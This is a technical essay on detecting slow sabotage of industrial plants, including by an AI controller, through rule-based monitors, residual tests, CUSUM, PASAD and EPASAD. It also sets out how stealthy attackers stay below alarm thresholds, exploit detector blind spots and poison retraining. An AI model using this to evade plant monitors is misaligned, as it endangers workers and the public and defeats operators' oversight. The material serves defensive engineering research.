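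## What does a monitor gain by following the state of the plant?

A monitor that follows the plant's state can stop a command that would have been safe an hour ago but is dangerous now. It can also add up small changes and estimate damage that no sensor measures. To do this, it needs knowledge of the plant that engineers write down or software learns from records, and it will miss whatever that knowledge doesn't cover.

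### Distance to the unsafe region

The simplest method is to list the dangerous combinations and compare the plant's readings with them. In Carcano's simplified reactor, one rule raises an alarm when the water is hotter than 120 degrees and the pump is turning at less than 40 revolutions per second.

An alarm that sounds only after the plant has entered the unsafe region may come too late, so Carcano also measures how far away the region is. Suppose a variable has the value x and is dangerous between a and b. Its distance from danger is

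d = a − x if x is below a

d = x − b if x is above b

d = 0 if x lies between them

The distance to a rule is the sum of these distances over all its variables, and the distance to the unsafe region is the distance to the nearest rule. If the water is at 100 degrees and the pump turns at 45 revolutions per second, the temperature is 20 away from danger and the pump speed is 5 away, so the distance is 25. A shrinking distance means the plant is moving towards danger, even if every command has been harmless. In the invented vessel, an alarm set at a sum of 1.4 would have sounded at the eighth pair of commands, three pairs before the vessel became unsafe.

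The measure is crude because it adds degrees to revolutions, so it depends on the units. It also works badly for switches. Carcano describes a system that is dangerous above 100 degrees when its drain valve is closed. At 500 degrees with the valve open, the distance is only 1, because a single command can change the valve's value from 1 to 0. At 81 degrees with the valve closed, the distance is 19. An alarm set at a distance of 10 would sound whenever the plant ran hot with its valve open, which is normal.

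His solution is to learn a threshold from normal operation. The software uses only the times when the switches are already in their dangerous positions, and records the closest the other variables came to danger. Anything closer is suspicious. This assumes that nobody attacked the plant during the learning period and that the period included everything the plant legitimately does.

Carcano tested the alarms for fifteen days on laboratory traffic that mixed normal operation with simulated attacks made of permitted commands. His daily figures add up to about 270,000 alerts that the software should have raised. It missed 86 of them and raised 517 false ones. This low error rate mainly shows that the software recognised dangerous states someone had already described. Most errors probably arose because the monitor's copy of the plant's readings was briefly out of date. Carcano had deliberately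 flooded the network with traffic to test this effect. False alarms would also make up a larger share of alerts in practice, because real attacks are much rarer than the simulated ones. At the tested rate, a plant that nobody was attacking would get 20 to 47 alarms a day, all of them false.

The test could not measure how many dangerous states the rules left out. Carcano acknowledges that the method misses any critical state nobody has described, and that writing the rules takes considerable effort. At the Goodyear plant, a rule would have had to combine the positions of two valves with the presence of steam in a vessel that was out of service. Someone writing rules for normal production could easily have left that one out.

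### Relations that must hold

An *invariant* is a relation among sensor readings, settings and actuator commands that holds whenever the plant is working properly. For example, if water flows into a tank and none flows out, the level must rise. Unlike critical-state rules, which describe what must not happen, invariants describe normal behaviour, so they can reveal a problem nobody foresaw.

Engineers can write invariants from the plant's design, but large plants need a great many of them. *A systematic framework to generate invariants for anomaly detection* (Feng et al., 2019) therefore presents a way to generate them automatically. However, invariants learned from records of the whole operation have to be loose enough to fit everything the plant does.

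*SAIN* (Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the value of following the plant's state with a miniature factory, in which a robotic gripper carries workpieces to a scanner and then to a warehouse rack. The gripper moves horizontally in some phases, but in one phase it must only rotate, because a horizontal movement would drive it into the rack. A rule learned from the whole job can't prevent this collision, because horizontal movement is normal in other phases and the rule permits it whenever the position and target are in their usual ranges.

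SAIN learns separate rules for each phase. It first analyses the PLC's program to find the phases, the conditions for moving from one to the next, and the variables that affect each actuator. It then divides records of normal operation by phase and uses each phase's records to set each variable's permitted range in that phase. While the plant runs, a monitor inside the PLC works out the current phase from the plant's variables and rejects any outside request to change a variable that would break the rules for that phase.

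Abbas and colleagues tried 15 attacks on the factory and two on a simulated chemical plant. SAIN stopped all 17. Feng and colleagues' method detected five, and VetPLC, which also learns time limits, detected six. In one attack, the researchers raised the gripper's target position by a fraction of a unit at a time. SAIN detected the attack because, in that phase, the target had to stay between 890 and 910 and the motor had to be off.

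The false alarm rates at the two plants were very different:

| Method | Miniature factory | Simulated chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 51% | 2% |
| VetPLC | 25% | 1% |
| SAIN | 2% | 1% |

Taking the phase into account helped greatly in the factory, where the relations between variables change from phase to phase. It made almost no difference to false alarms at the chemical plant, so the benefit probably depends on how much a plant's normal behaviour varies.

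The comparison of detection rates is less informative because Abbas and colleagues rebuilt the two older methods themselves and chose many of the attacks to exploit loose rules. The detection rate of five out of 17 is therefore a poor guide to how Feng and colleagues' method would do against attacks chosen by someone else.

SAIN blocks the changes it flags, so even with a 2% false alarm rate, an operator would have about two of every 100 legitimate changes blocked, possibly during an emergency. Abbas and colleagues attribute these errors to ranges that are too tight and say that complete records of normal operation are hard to collect. They set SAIN's ranges from two days of data. Carcano warns that a detector may raise an alarm at a monthly job because the job did not occur during training.

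SAIN also assumes that the PLC's program is correct, and engineers have to regenerate the rules whenever they change the program. It checks requests from outside the PLC, which would include setpoints from a supervisory AI controller. It would not help against malware like Stuxnet that has taken over the PLC itself.

Learned rules can be difficult for operators to understand or correct. *GeCos Replacing Experts* describes a detector that learns readable models from a plant's past data, and reports that it performs as well as rules written by experts. *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, Help Net Security's report on work at RWTH Aachen University, describes another weakness in detectors that have to convert continuous readings, such as a tank's level, into discrete labels. If "normal" covers 40% to 80%, a tank can slowly fill from 41% to 79% without its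 label changing.

### Order and timing

A *sequence rule* specifies the order in which operations may occur, the time that must pass between them, or both. For the traffic lights described earlier, a rule might let the side road's light turn green only after the main road's light has been red for three seconds. The controller has to record when the main road's light turned red, but it doesn't need a model of how cars move.

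One such rule in SAIN lets the gripper start moving vertically towards the scanner only when it has finished moving horizontally and rotating, and both motors are off. Abbas and colleagues tried to start that phase early by changing the variable that tells the PLC which phase to run. The new value was legitimate at other points in the job, but SAIN rejected it because the gripper had not finished the previous phase.

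A sequence rule can also guard against a missing command, such as the one to reopen the valve at the Goodyear plant. A rule that forbade steam cleaning until the valve was open would have blocked the cleaning, provided the control system received the valve's position even if people turned it by hand.

Time limits are less useful when damage depends on how a machine moves between two points. In another of Abbas and colleagues' attacks, the gripper repeatedly sped up and slowed down, which made the workpiece swing and fall, but the gripper still arrived on time. SAIN caught the attack because it had learned a narrow range of speeds for that phase.

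Sequence rules cause false alarms when there are several legitimate ways to do a job. Abbas and colleagues found that events that occur one after another in one phase may occur at the same time in another, so a single rule for both phases will sometimes be wrong. Repairs and start-ups are likely to cause false alarms too, because workers may skip or repeat steps. If engineers allow every sequence that someone might need, the rules may no longer exclude the dangerous ones.

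### Limits on total change

A budget limits how much a variable may change over an hour or a day. In a hypothetical plant, a controller may raise or lower a temperature setpoint by up to 2 degrees at a time, but the setpoint may not move more than 10 degrees from any value it held in the previous 24 hours. This budget prevents the controller from reaching a dangerous temperature in one afternoon through many small increases.

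Engineers have to decide what the monitor counts. If the controller raises the setpoint by 2 degrees and lowers it again thirty times, the net change is zero but the total movement is 120 degrees. A budget on net change limits gradual drift, and a budget on total movement limits the repeated heating and cooling that can crack metal. The monitor should also count over the most recent 24 hours, because if the budget resets at midnight, the controller can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after.

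Budgets need very little knowledge of the plant, so they are easy to set up. But a budget only slows down a patient attacker, who could raise the temperature by 5 degrees every day for a week. Catching this attacker also requires watching for longer trends, which is a statistical problem if the daily change is small enough to be lost in the noise. Starting up a cold plant may use a week's budget in a morning, so operators would need an exemption for such occasions, which an insider could also request.

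### Damage that no sensor shows

A monitor can estimate wear from the plant's history even if no sensor measures it. The standard method for metal fatigue is *Miner's rule*, which treats each loading cycle as using up a fraction of a part's life:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles the part has been through at one level of severity, and N₁ is the number it would survive if every cycle were that severe. The other terms are defined the same way for other levels of severity. Engineers expect the part to fail when D reaches about 1.

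In an invented example, a part goes through 10 cycles a day and can survive 20,000 mild cycles, so it lasts 2,000 days. If a controller instead runs harsher cycles that are still within every permitted range, the part can survive only 2,000 of them and lasts 200 days. If half of each day's cycles are mild and half are harsh, D rises by 5/20,000 + 5/2,000 = 0.00275 a day, and the part lasts about 364 days.

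A monitor that only counted cycles would report ten a day in all three cases. One that calculated D would show on the first day of harsh cycles that the part was wearing out ten times as fast as before, more than six months before it was due to fail. At Natanz, a similar monitor could have counted how often the centrifuge rotors passed through their critical speeds, if it had received true readings.

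Miner's rule is an approximation. Apparently identical parts can fail at very different values of D, and the rule ignores the order of the cycles, which can affect how quickly metal cracks. Engineers also need test data for each part and a reasonable estimate of how worn it was when the monitor started counting. The rate of wear is probably more useful than the predicted date of failure, because a tenfold increase is worth investigating even if the prediction is wrong by a factor of two.

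Process safety engineers already deal with slow damage by setting *integrity operating windows*. These are limits on variables such as temperature, pressure and chemical composition, beyond which equipment may deteriorate faster than planned. They can be much stricter than the limits that prevent an immediate accident, because a vessel may withstand a temperature for an afternoon but corrode badly if kept at it for a year.

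Under the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on these windows, operators should act immediately when a variable crosses the most serious limits, while for others they have a set time to bring it back. A plant with such windows already has some of the rules that a monitor for this kind of sabotage would need. But specialists have to work out how each piece of equipment could deteriorate, and a window doesn't protect against a kind of damage they did not consider.

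### Simulating a command before releasing it

A look-ahead check uses a plant model to predict the state a command would produce, and releases the command only if that state is safe. Engineers don't have to list every dangerous sequence or set a budget for every variable, because the model calculates the result of each command from the plant's current state.

Lin and colleagues proposed such a check for commands on power grids. A power-flow calculation can predict how much power each line will carry after a breaker opens. Suppose three identical lines share a load of 240 megawatts and each can safely carry 130. Opening the breaker on one line leaves 120 megawatts on each of the others, which is safe. Opening a second breaker would put all 240 on the last line and overload it. A look-ahead check would allow the first command and block the second, although both are routine.

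The prediction depends on the accuracy of the model and of the readings it starts from. If one of the lines is already out of service and the monitor's data doesn't show it, the check will approve the wrong command. Engineers must also decide how far ahead to look. A new setpoint may take an hour to heat a vessel, so a prediction for the next minute would miss the danger. But small errors in the model can grow over a longer period.

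Whether a command is safe can also depend on what comes after it. *Quantifying impact on safety from cyber-attacks on cyber-physical systems* (Vlahakis, Provan and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers every attack that a set of assumptions allows. One such assumption might be that an attacker can't falsify a signal for more than two steps in a row. The method starts with all the permitted plant states and removes those from which an allowed attack could push the plant out of the set in one step. It repeats this with the smaller set until there are no more states to remove. No allowed attack can drive the plant from any of the remaining states into danger.

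This calculation lets designers see how much safety a plant would lose under different attacks. An attacker who breaks its assumptions can still cause damage from a state classed as safe.

### Warning that an attack could succeed

All these methods work less well if someone has falsified the readings. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitor that calculates whether an attack could succeed without setting off the plant's existing alarm. The monitor doesn't try to decide whether an attack is under way.

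That alarm compares the sensor readings with the predictions of a plant model. The difference, called the *residual*, is never exactly zero, so an attacker can falsify the readings slightly without triggering the alarm. Azzam and colleagues calculate how far the true state could have moved from the estimated one under such an attack. This gives a region around the estimate that should contain the true state with 95% confidence. The monitor then predicts the plant's course over the next 500 steps, about 15 minutes, and checks at each step whether this region overlaps the unsafe one.

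If they first overlap after m steps, the monitor calculates

suspicion = F / (1 + m)

where F is the overlapping share of the region around the estimate. F represents how feasible a hidden attack is, and the rest of the formula represents how near the plant is to danger. If half the region overlaps after four steps, suspicion is 0.1. If half of it already overlaps now, suspicion is 0.5.

Azzam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor. In one run, false level readings from hour 30 made the controller slowly overfill the reactor until it overflowed at about hour 67. The existing alarm didn't catch the attack in time, but the new monitor gave its more serious warning at about hour 48. In another run, the operators were lowering the reactor's pressure when the attack began at hour 70. The serious warning came at about hour 75, 13 hours before the damage. A simple measure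 of distance from danger would have been misleading, because the falsified readings showed the pressure moving to safer levels.

The attacks in these tests falsified sensor readings, so they differ from sabotage through individually harmless commands. But the same calculation could help when the readings are accurate, because it also predicts how the plant's state will change.

The more serious warning means that a hidden attack could cause damage within two steps, or about four seconds, yet in the first run the reactor didn't overflow for another 19 hours. The warning is based on the worst case for what the attacker has already done, so it can't predict when an accident will happen. The less serious warning was on for most of the time before the attack began, so operators who treated it as an alarm would soon learn to ignore it.

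Azzam and colleagues did not measure false alarms because, they say, the monitor isn't meant to detect attacks. That is reasonable for the less serious warning, which they would use to start collecting evidence. In their example, a disgruntled employee reprograms a PLC and leaves before the damage occurs, and the warning prompts the plant to save its door records and command logs while they still exist. The more serious warning might lead operators to hand the reactor over to a backup controller. Before relying on it for that, a plant's owners would want to know how often it sounds when nothing is wrong, which can't be learned from two simulated attacks.

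## How can slow drift be told from noise?

A drift too small to notice in any single reading becomes visible when a monitor adds up many readings. Someone whose bathroom scales vary by a kilogram from morning to morning can't tell from one weighing whether he has gained 200 grams. If the readings average 200 grams more for several months, he probably has. But the smaller the drift, the more readings the monitor needs, and the plant keeps drifting while the monitor collects them.

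### Predict, compare, accumulate, alarm

Many detectors of slow drift use the residual, which is the plant's real reading minus the predicted one. The monitor uses a plant model to predict the next reading from the plant's estimated state and the latest commands. When the real reading arrives, the monitor adds the residual to a running total and raises an alarm if the total crosses a threshold.

If the model predicts a tank level of 52.0% and the sensor reads 52.3%, the residual is 0.3 percentage points. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, this one is 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Engineers often express residuals in standard deviations so that the same threshold works for temperatures, pressures and levels.

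The simplest detector keeps no running total and raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold, such as 3. Suppose the residuals are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In normal operation, about one reading in 740 will exceed 3 by chance. If something raises every residual by 0.5, the detector will take about 161 readings on average to raise an alarm. It has the same weakness as a per-command check, because it tests each reading on its own.

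### The cumulative sum test

Simply adding up the residuals doesn't work either. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, explains that the sum of random errors wanders further and further from zero, so it would eventually cross any fixed threshold even if nothing were wrong. The usual remedy is the *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

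S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − κ)

Here r(k) is the residual at reading k, and S starts at zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the small constant κ makes S tend to fall when the plant behaves normally. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from going negative. Otherwise, a long quiet period would build up a deficit that a later drift would first have to overcome.

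With κ = 0.25, a few invented residuals give these sums:

| Reading | Residual r | Sum S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.70 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2.25 |

None of these residuals is unusual, but S is rising because most of the later ones are positive.

The best value of κ is half the shift that the engineers want to detect. According to Bourazas, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that this choice gives the fastest detection of that shift among all tests with the same rate of false alarms. For a shift of 0.5, κ should therefore be 0.25. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund then gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

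N ≈ (e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1) / 2a²

where a is κ minus the shift, and b is h + 1.166. Take h = 8. In normal operation the shift is 0, so a is 0.25 and N is about 738. When the shift is 0.5, a is −0.25 and N is about 29. The cumulative sum test therefore raises false alarms about as often as the single threshold at 3, but it notices the drift more than five times as fast.

Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and slows detection only modestly. The figures below for h = 16 come from Siegmund's approximation. Those for h = 10 are more exact and come from Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, which lists them for an equivalent test.

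| Test | Readings between false alarms | Readings to notice a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 3 | 740 | 161 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 8 | 738 | 29 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 10 | 2,072 | 37 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 16 | about 42,600 | 61 |

With one reading a minute, the last test gives a false alarm about once a month and detects the drift in about an hour. A single threshold with the same false alarm rate would take nearly four days to detect the same drift. False alarms add up because plants have many sensors. If a hundred of them each had a test with h = 8, the control room would get a false alarm about every seven minutes. With h = 16 it would get one about every seven hours, which is still a lot for operators who have other work to do.

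The cumulative sum is slightly slower than a single threshold when the shift is large. The test with h = 8 takes 4.15 readings on average to detect a shift of 2.5, according to Knoth, while the single threshold at 3 takes about 3.2. Plants can run both tests together, as Bourazas recommends.

Another common test replaces the sum with a weighted average in which recent readings count for more. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two for shifts in either direction, with settings that give the same rate of false alarms. The cumulative sum takes 38 readings to detect a shift of 0.5, and the weighted average takes 40. For a shift of 3, they take 2.6 and 2.4 readings, respectively. Using past readings at all matters far more than the choice between these two methods.

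The cumulative sum also shows roughly when the drift began, which was probably just after S was last at zero. Investigators can then look up the commands the plant received around then.

### Where the calculation breaks down

If a plant carries out its commands exactly as the model predicts, it produces no unusual residuals, even if the commands are leading it into danger. A good model would have predicted each small increase that made the invented vessel unsafe, so the residuals would have stayed near zero.

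A residual test detects changes that the recorded commands don't explain, such as a falsified gauge, a valve that someone closed by hand, or a worn pump that delivers less water than it should. The test would not detect an AI controller that openly sends harmful setpoints. To catch that kind of drift, the monitor has to compare the plant with something other than a prediction based on the commands. For example, it could apply the cumulative sum to the difference between each setpoint and its usual value at that stage of production.

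The worked figures also assume that each residual is independent of the previous one, but real errors often persist. If the model predicts a temperature slightly too low at noon, its prediction will probably still be too low a minute later. In an example from Bourazas, a test that should raise a false alarm every 200 readings on average raises one every 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next. The standard remedy is to fit a model that accounts for the persistence and test what is left over, though how well this works depends on how accurate that model is.

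Watching for drift in both directions requires a second sum for negative residuals, which roughly halves the time between false alarms. The two-sided version of the test with h = 8 would give a false alarm about every 370 readings.

The calculation assumes a shift that appears suddenly and stays constant, but a patient attacker might increase it gradually. Knoth's software package *Statistical Process Control* (2024) includes separate calculations for this case. As a rough estimate, suppose the shift grows by 0.001 at each reading. Without noise, the shift would take 250 readings to exceed κ, and the sum would take about another 126 to reach 8. Noise will often trigger the alarm earlier, but usually still far later than 29 readings.

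Very small shifts are even harder to detect. With h = 8, a constant shift of 0.1 takes about 264 readings to cause an alarm. Since the test gives a false alarm every 738 readings on average, an operator would have good reason to doubt that alarm.

### Comparing a sensor with its own past

Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren (2018), in *Truth Will Out*, designed PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy-Attack Detection) to learn the usual patterns in a sensor's readings and detect when new readings depart from them. It needs no plant model.

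Outdoor temperature is a simple example. Two numbers, the average temperature and the size of the swing between night and afternoon, describe most of a day's temperature curve. The rest is mostly noise. If the daily swing disappeared one week, the second number would drop sharply, even if every temperature that week was normal for the season.

PASAD finds such patterns automatically. It first cuts a record of normal readings into overlapping windows of equal length. With five readings and windows of three, the first window contains readings 1 to 3, the second 2 to 4, and the third 3 to 5. In two of their tests, Aoudi and colleagues cut 10,000 readings into 5,001 windows of 5,000 readings each.

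The software then applies *singular value decomposition*, a standard matrix calculation that finds the patterns from which the windows can best be rebuilt and ranks them by importance. Engineers keep the top few and discard the rest as noise. In those two tests, Aoudi and colleagues kept 26 and 16 patterns, reducing each window of 5,000 readings to one number per pattern, which gives the amount of that pattern in the window.

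These lists are points in a space with one dimension for each pattern. Windows from normal operation form a cluster, and PASAD calculates its centre. For each new reading, it takes the latest window and measures the squared distance from that centre:

D = ‖c − Uᵀx‖²

Here x is the latest window, the columns of U are the chosen patterns, and c is the centre of the normal cluster. PASAD raises an alarm when D reaches a threshold, which Aoudi and colleagues set just above the highest value of D in a further period of normal operation. The calculation is quick enough to run on a small single-board computer.

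PASAD uses only sensor readings, so it works the same way whether a change came from an intruder, an insider or an AI controller with full authority. It could therefore detect some commanded drifts that a residual test would miss. But a legitimate new setpoint may also trigger an alarm if the training data contained nothing similar.

### How well PASAD works

Aoudi and colleagues first tested PASAD on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measured variables. They designed three stealthy attacks to waste material or reduce the plant's performance without stopping it. One opened a steam valve that normally stays shut, and another held a gas release valve slightly further open than necessary. The third used a false reading to make the controller open the same gas valve too far. PASAD detected all three, including two in which the affected readings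 looked no different to the eye.

The other two attacks aimed to damage the reactor. In one, the attacker held a cooling-water valve slightly less open than usual, a setting that looks ordinary but becomes dangerous if it lasts for hours. In the other, he falsified the pressure reading. Both attacks took the simulated plant to its safety limits in about eight hours, and PASAD raised the alarm long before then.

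Aoudi and colleagues also compared PASAD with a method that predicts each reading from the previous few and applies a cumulative sum to the residuals. Both methods detected the attack that falsified the pressure reading, but only PASAD detected the one that held the gas valve open. The researchers attribute this to PASAD's better handling of noise. Another possible reason is that a prediction based on recent readings follows a slow drift, so the residual stays small. The comparison covered only two attacks, so it doesn't show that PASAD is better in general.

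The tests on data from real equipment are harder to interpret. PASAD detected what Aoudi and colleagues call the "great majority" of attacks in data from a small working water-treatment plant, but they give no count. It raised only a few alarms on 106 days of data from a water-distribution plant in Sweden, but nobody established whether these were false. Aoudi and colleagues say this depends on whether operators want to know about the abrupt changes that caused them. PASAD also raised only a few alarms on 28 days of simulated data without attacks.

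The settings also varied across the tests of the three stealthy attacks, from 1,700 to 10,000 training readings and from 3 to 26 patterns. Aoudi and colleagues chose them using general guidelines, but a plant's owners would have to choose before knowing what an attack might look like. PASAD also checks one sensor at a time, and each test showed a sensor in which the attack was visible. A control room would have to watch many sensors and deal with false alarms from all of them. *Process-Aware Defenses for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Aoudi, 2021) includes a later version that handles many sensors together, as well as a live trial in a paper factory.

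### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

PASAD sets a threshold on distance from the centre, so its boundary is a sphere, but normal windows rarely form a sphere. Suppose they reach 10 units from the centre in one direction but only 1 unit in another. The sphere needs a radius of 10 to contain them all, so a window that lies 8 units from the centre in the second direction is still inside the sphere, even though it is far outside the normal cluster.

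*EPASAD* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) replaces the sphere with an ellipsoid, which has a separate radius for each direction. In this example the radii would be about 10 and 1, so the window that moved 8 units would be well outside. The method uses the smallest such ellipsoid that contains all the normal windows, and can enlarge it slightly to reduce false alarms. The new boundary requires almost no extra computation.

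They tested both detectors on the simulated chemical plant and on C-town, a simulated water network. For the chemical plant they added two "micro-stealthy" attacks, meant to have even smaller effects than the earlier ones. The table gives *recall*: of the readings taken during attacks, the share that the detector flagged.

| Attacks | PASAD | EPASAD |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, micro-stealthy | 7.5% | 17.3% |
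| Chemical plant, stealthy | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Chemical plant, direct damage | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| C-town, 14 attacks | 54.8% | 64.3% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The largest relative gain is for the micro-stealthy attacks, where EPASAD still misses more than four-fifths of the readings. These figures understate how many attacks the detectors catch, because the chemical plant results are averages over all the sensors, many of which an attack may hardly affect. Every reading also counts as part of the attack from the moment the attacker acts, even though the plant takes time to respond.

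The number of attacks detected is probably more useful to a plant's owner. EPASAD detected all 14 attacks on C-town, while PASAD missed two. EPASAD also cut the detection delay for one attack from 52 hours to 18, and immediately detected another that had taken PASAD 22 hours. But it was two to six hours slower on three attacks, which contradicts Maurya and colleagues' claim that EPASAD will always perform better than PASAD.

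EPASAD's false alarm rate on C-town was 3.7%, compared with 4.4% for PASAD. C-town produces one set of readings an hour, so either rate would mean about one false alarm per day of normal operation. The chemical plant results include no comparable figure because Maurya and colleagues used all the normal data from that plant to set both boundaries and had none left on which to count false alarms.

In *Passive Methods for Detection of Subtle Process Variations*, Li tries to combine the two approaches. The method uses a physical model of the plant and a noise filter, and Li applies it to a simulated nuclear reactor. It targets subtle changes because, according to Li, existing techniques are already effective against sudden ones.

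### Drift without an attacker

Plants also drift for innocent reasons. Deposits build up inside heat exchangers (fouling), so the plant needs more steam to reach the same temperature. Pumps wear out and catalysts become less active. Cooling water is warmer in summer, and a new batch of ore or fuel may behave differently from the last.

Any of these changes could shift a residual by half a standard deviation. The cumulative sum test with h = 8 would then raise an alarm after about 29 readings, just as it would during an attack. If an operator reset the test without fixing the cause, the alarm would return after about 29 more. PASAD has the same problem. Aoudi and colleagues tested it on 28 days of normal data but trained it on only 20 hours, which is too short to include a change of season or much fouling in a real plant.

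The usual solution is to retrain the detector on newer data. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites a test plant that had changed so much that a detector trained on old data became useless. It also mentions software for predicting the flow of material in an industrial boiler, which needed retraining because the way the boiler was fed kept changing. Without retraining, a detector will eventually raise false alarms, but repeated retraining on recent data can lead it to accept a harmful drift as normal.

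Engineers can give the monitor more information about innocent causes of drift. For example, a model that includes cooling water temperature won't produce a large residual every summer. They can also keep the original baseline alongside the retrained one and investigate if the two differ by more than a set limit. If fouling alone pushes the difference past that limit, the heat exchanger probably needs cleaning anyway.

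Ageing is the most difficult case because a saboteur may be trying to cause wear. A deliberately worn pump can produce the same readings as an old one. The monitor can compare the pump's decline with an estimate based on its past use, such as one from Miner's rule. But if a controller has been running the pump through unusually harsh cycles, that estimate will predict a rapid decline too. Engineers then need to find out why the controller ran those cycles.

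A simpler test for fouling is to clean the heat exchanger. Its readings should return close to the original baseline, and if they don't, something else caused at least part of the drift.

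## What can stay hidden from a monitor that sees the whole history?

A monitor that stores every reading a plant has ever produced can still miss a manipulation that leaves no trace in those readings. More readings from the same sensors and better software don't help. The defender has to make the manipulation detectable by adding sensors or sending small test signals through the plant.

### Two explanations for the same readings

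In a hypothetical plant, two tanks stand on a single scale that shows only their combined weight. If someone pumps water from the left tank to the right one, the reading stays the same until the right tank overflows. Nobody could tell from the scale alone that the water had moved, even with a year of readings.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general condition. Let y(x, v, t) be the sensor readings at time t when the plant starts in state x and someone applies the manipulation v. The manipulation is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without it, from some starting state x′:

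y(x, v, t) = y(x′, 0, t) at every time t

If an attack produces the same readings as normal operation, a monitor that relies on those readings will raise an alarm during the attack only if it also raises the same alarm in normal operation. A per-command check fails for the same reason, though it sees only a single command rather than the whole history of readings.

The condition applies only to manipulation that is missing from the monitor's records, such as a command altered on its way to the pump, a valve turned by hand, or a falsified reading. If the monitor had an accurate record of the pump's commands, it could work out where the water went. Setpoints that an AI controller openly sends are therefore not hidden in this sense, although the monitor may still fail to recognise the danger.

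Pasqualetti and colleagues assume a linear plant without noise and a monitor that has an exact model of it but doesn't know its starting state. They also assume the attacker knows the model and the plant's full state at all times and has unlimited computing power. These assumptions favour the attacker, so an undetectable attack may be possible in theory but beyond the ability of any real intruder. Real plants also depart from linear models, so an attack that fits the model perfectly may still leave traces in the plant.

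A monitor that checks how readings change over time can detect many manipulations of the plant itself. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines each moment's readings separately can't detect any, because some plant state always fits the readings. Designers can calculate the smallest number of variables and sensors that someone would have to manipulate to stay undetectable. Adding a sensor never lowers this number and may raise it. If each tank had its own level gauge, hiding the transfer would require falsifying both gauges.

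### Hiding in the noise

Real readings are noisy, so a small manipulation can pass for ordinary error for a while. The important questions are then how long detection takes and how many false alarms the operators will accept.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study a noisy linear plant with honest sensors, where someone replaces the commands on their way to the actuators. They call an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector can do better than a random guess. For other attacks they use a number ε (epsilon), which is small when the attack is hard to detect. If a detector has to catch the attack with some fixed probability, its chance p of a false alarm after k readings can't fall faster than roughly

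p ≈ e^(−εk)

so the number of readings it needs is at least about ln(1/p)/ε.

For a constant shift in independent Gaussian residuals, ε is half the square of the shift. If the operators accept a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 2,800 readings to detect, or nearly two days at one reading a minute. A shift of 0.05 takes about 11,000 readings, or nearly eight days. No detector can do much better.

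Bai and colleagues also calculate how much an attacker can achieve at each level of stealth. They measure the gap between the plant's true output and the output the monitor expects. For a plant with one sensor, an attack can increase the mean square of this gap by at most d times the normal variance of the residual, where

d − ln(1 + d) = 2ε

d is about 0.15 when ε is 0.005 and about 0.07 when ε is 0.00125. An attacker who takes four times as long to detect therefore gives up only about half of the error he could cause. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) derives formulas for this kind of trade-off that account for how the plant responds to slow and fast changes.

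When ε is 0, d is also 0, so a strictly stealthy attacker can't cause any additional error. But the assumptions exclude plants like the two tanks on one scale, where a sensor reading leaves part of the state unknown. The error is also in the monitor's estimate, so ruling it out doesn't rule out physical damage.

### How far can an undetected attacker get?

Researchers often rate a detector by the share of attacks it catches. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) argues that this measure is useless against an attacker who knows the detector and adjusts to it. Such an attacker always stays just below the alarm threshold, so every detector scores zero.

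A lower alarm threshold limits the damage by forcing an undetected attacker to follow normal behaviour more closely, but it also causes more false alarms. One proposal is to compare detectors at the same average time between false alarms, and to rate as better the one that lets an undetected attacker move the plant less per unit of time.

Their own tests show that a high detection rate can be misleading. In a room-sized water treatment plant built for research, a simple linear model and a test that accumulates residuals caught every attack they first tried on the stage that controls acidity. They then designed attacks to stay below the test's threshold, and no model could prevent damage from these indefinitely. An attacker needed less than three minutes to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters against a more detailed linear model, and more than five minutes against the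 best nonlinear model.

In another stage of the same plant, the attacker falsified a tank's level reading to make the tank overflow. Urbina and colleagues compared a test on single readings with the cumulative sum test. With the cumulative sum test set to give a false alarm about every 170 minutes, none of the 20 undetected attacks spilled any water. The test on single readings prevented overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. The 170-minute figure comes from an eight-hour run without attacks, so it is based on about three false alarms.

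They also used traffic recorded at a large US water utility with more than 100 PLCs, and found pairs of signals that normally rise and fall together. A model that predicted one signal from both limited the attacker more than a model of that signal alone, as long as he controlled only one of the pair.

This measure suits slow sabotage because a plant's owner can use it to work out how long he has to catch an attack, which he can't do with a detection rate such as 95%. For example, if a vessel is 12 degrees below its unsafe region and an undetected attacker can raise its temperature by at most 0.1 degrees an hour, the attacker needs at least 120 hours. A technician who checks the vessel with a separate thermometer every two days should find the problem in time.

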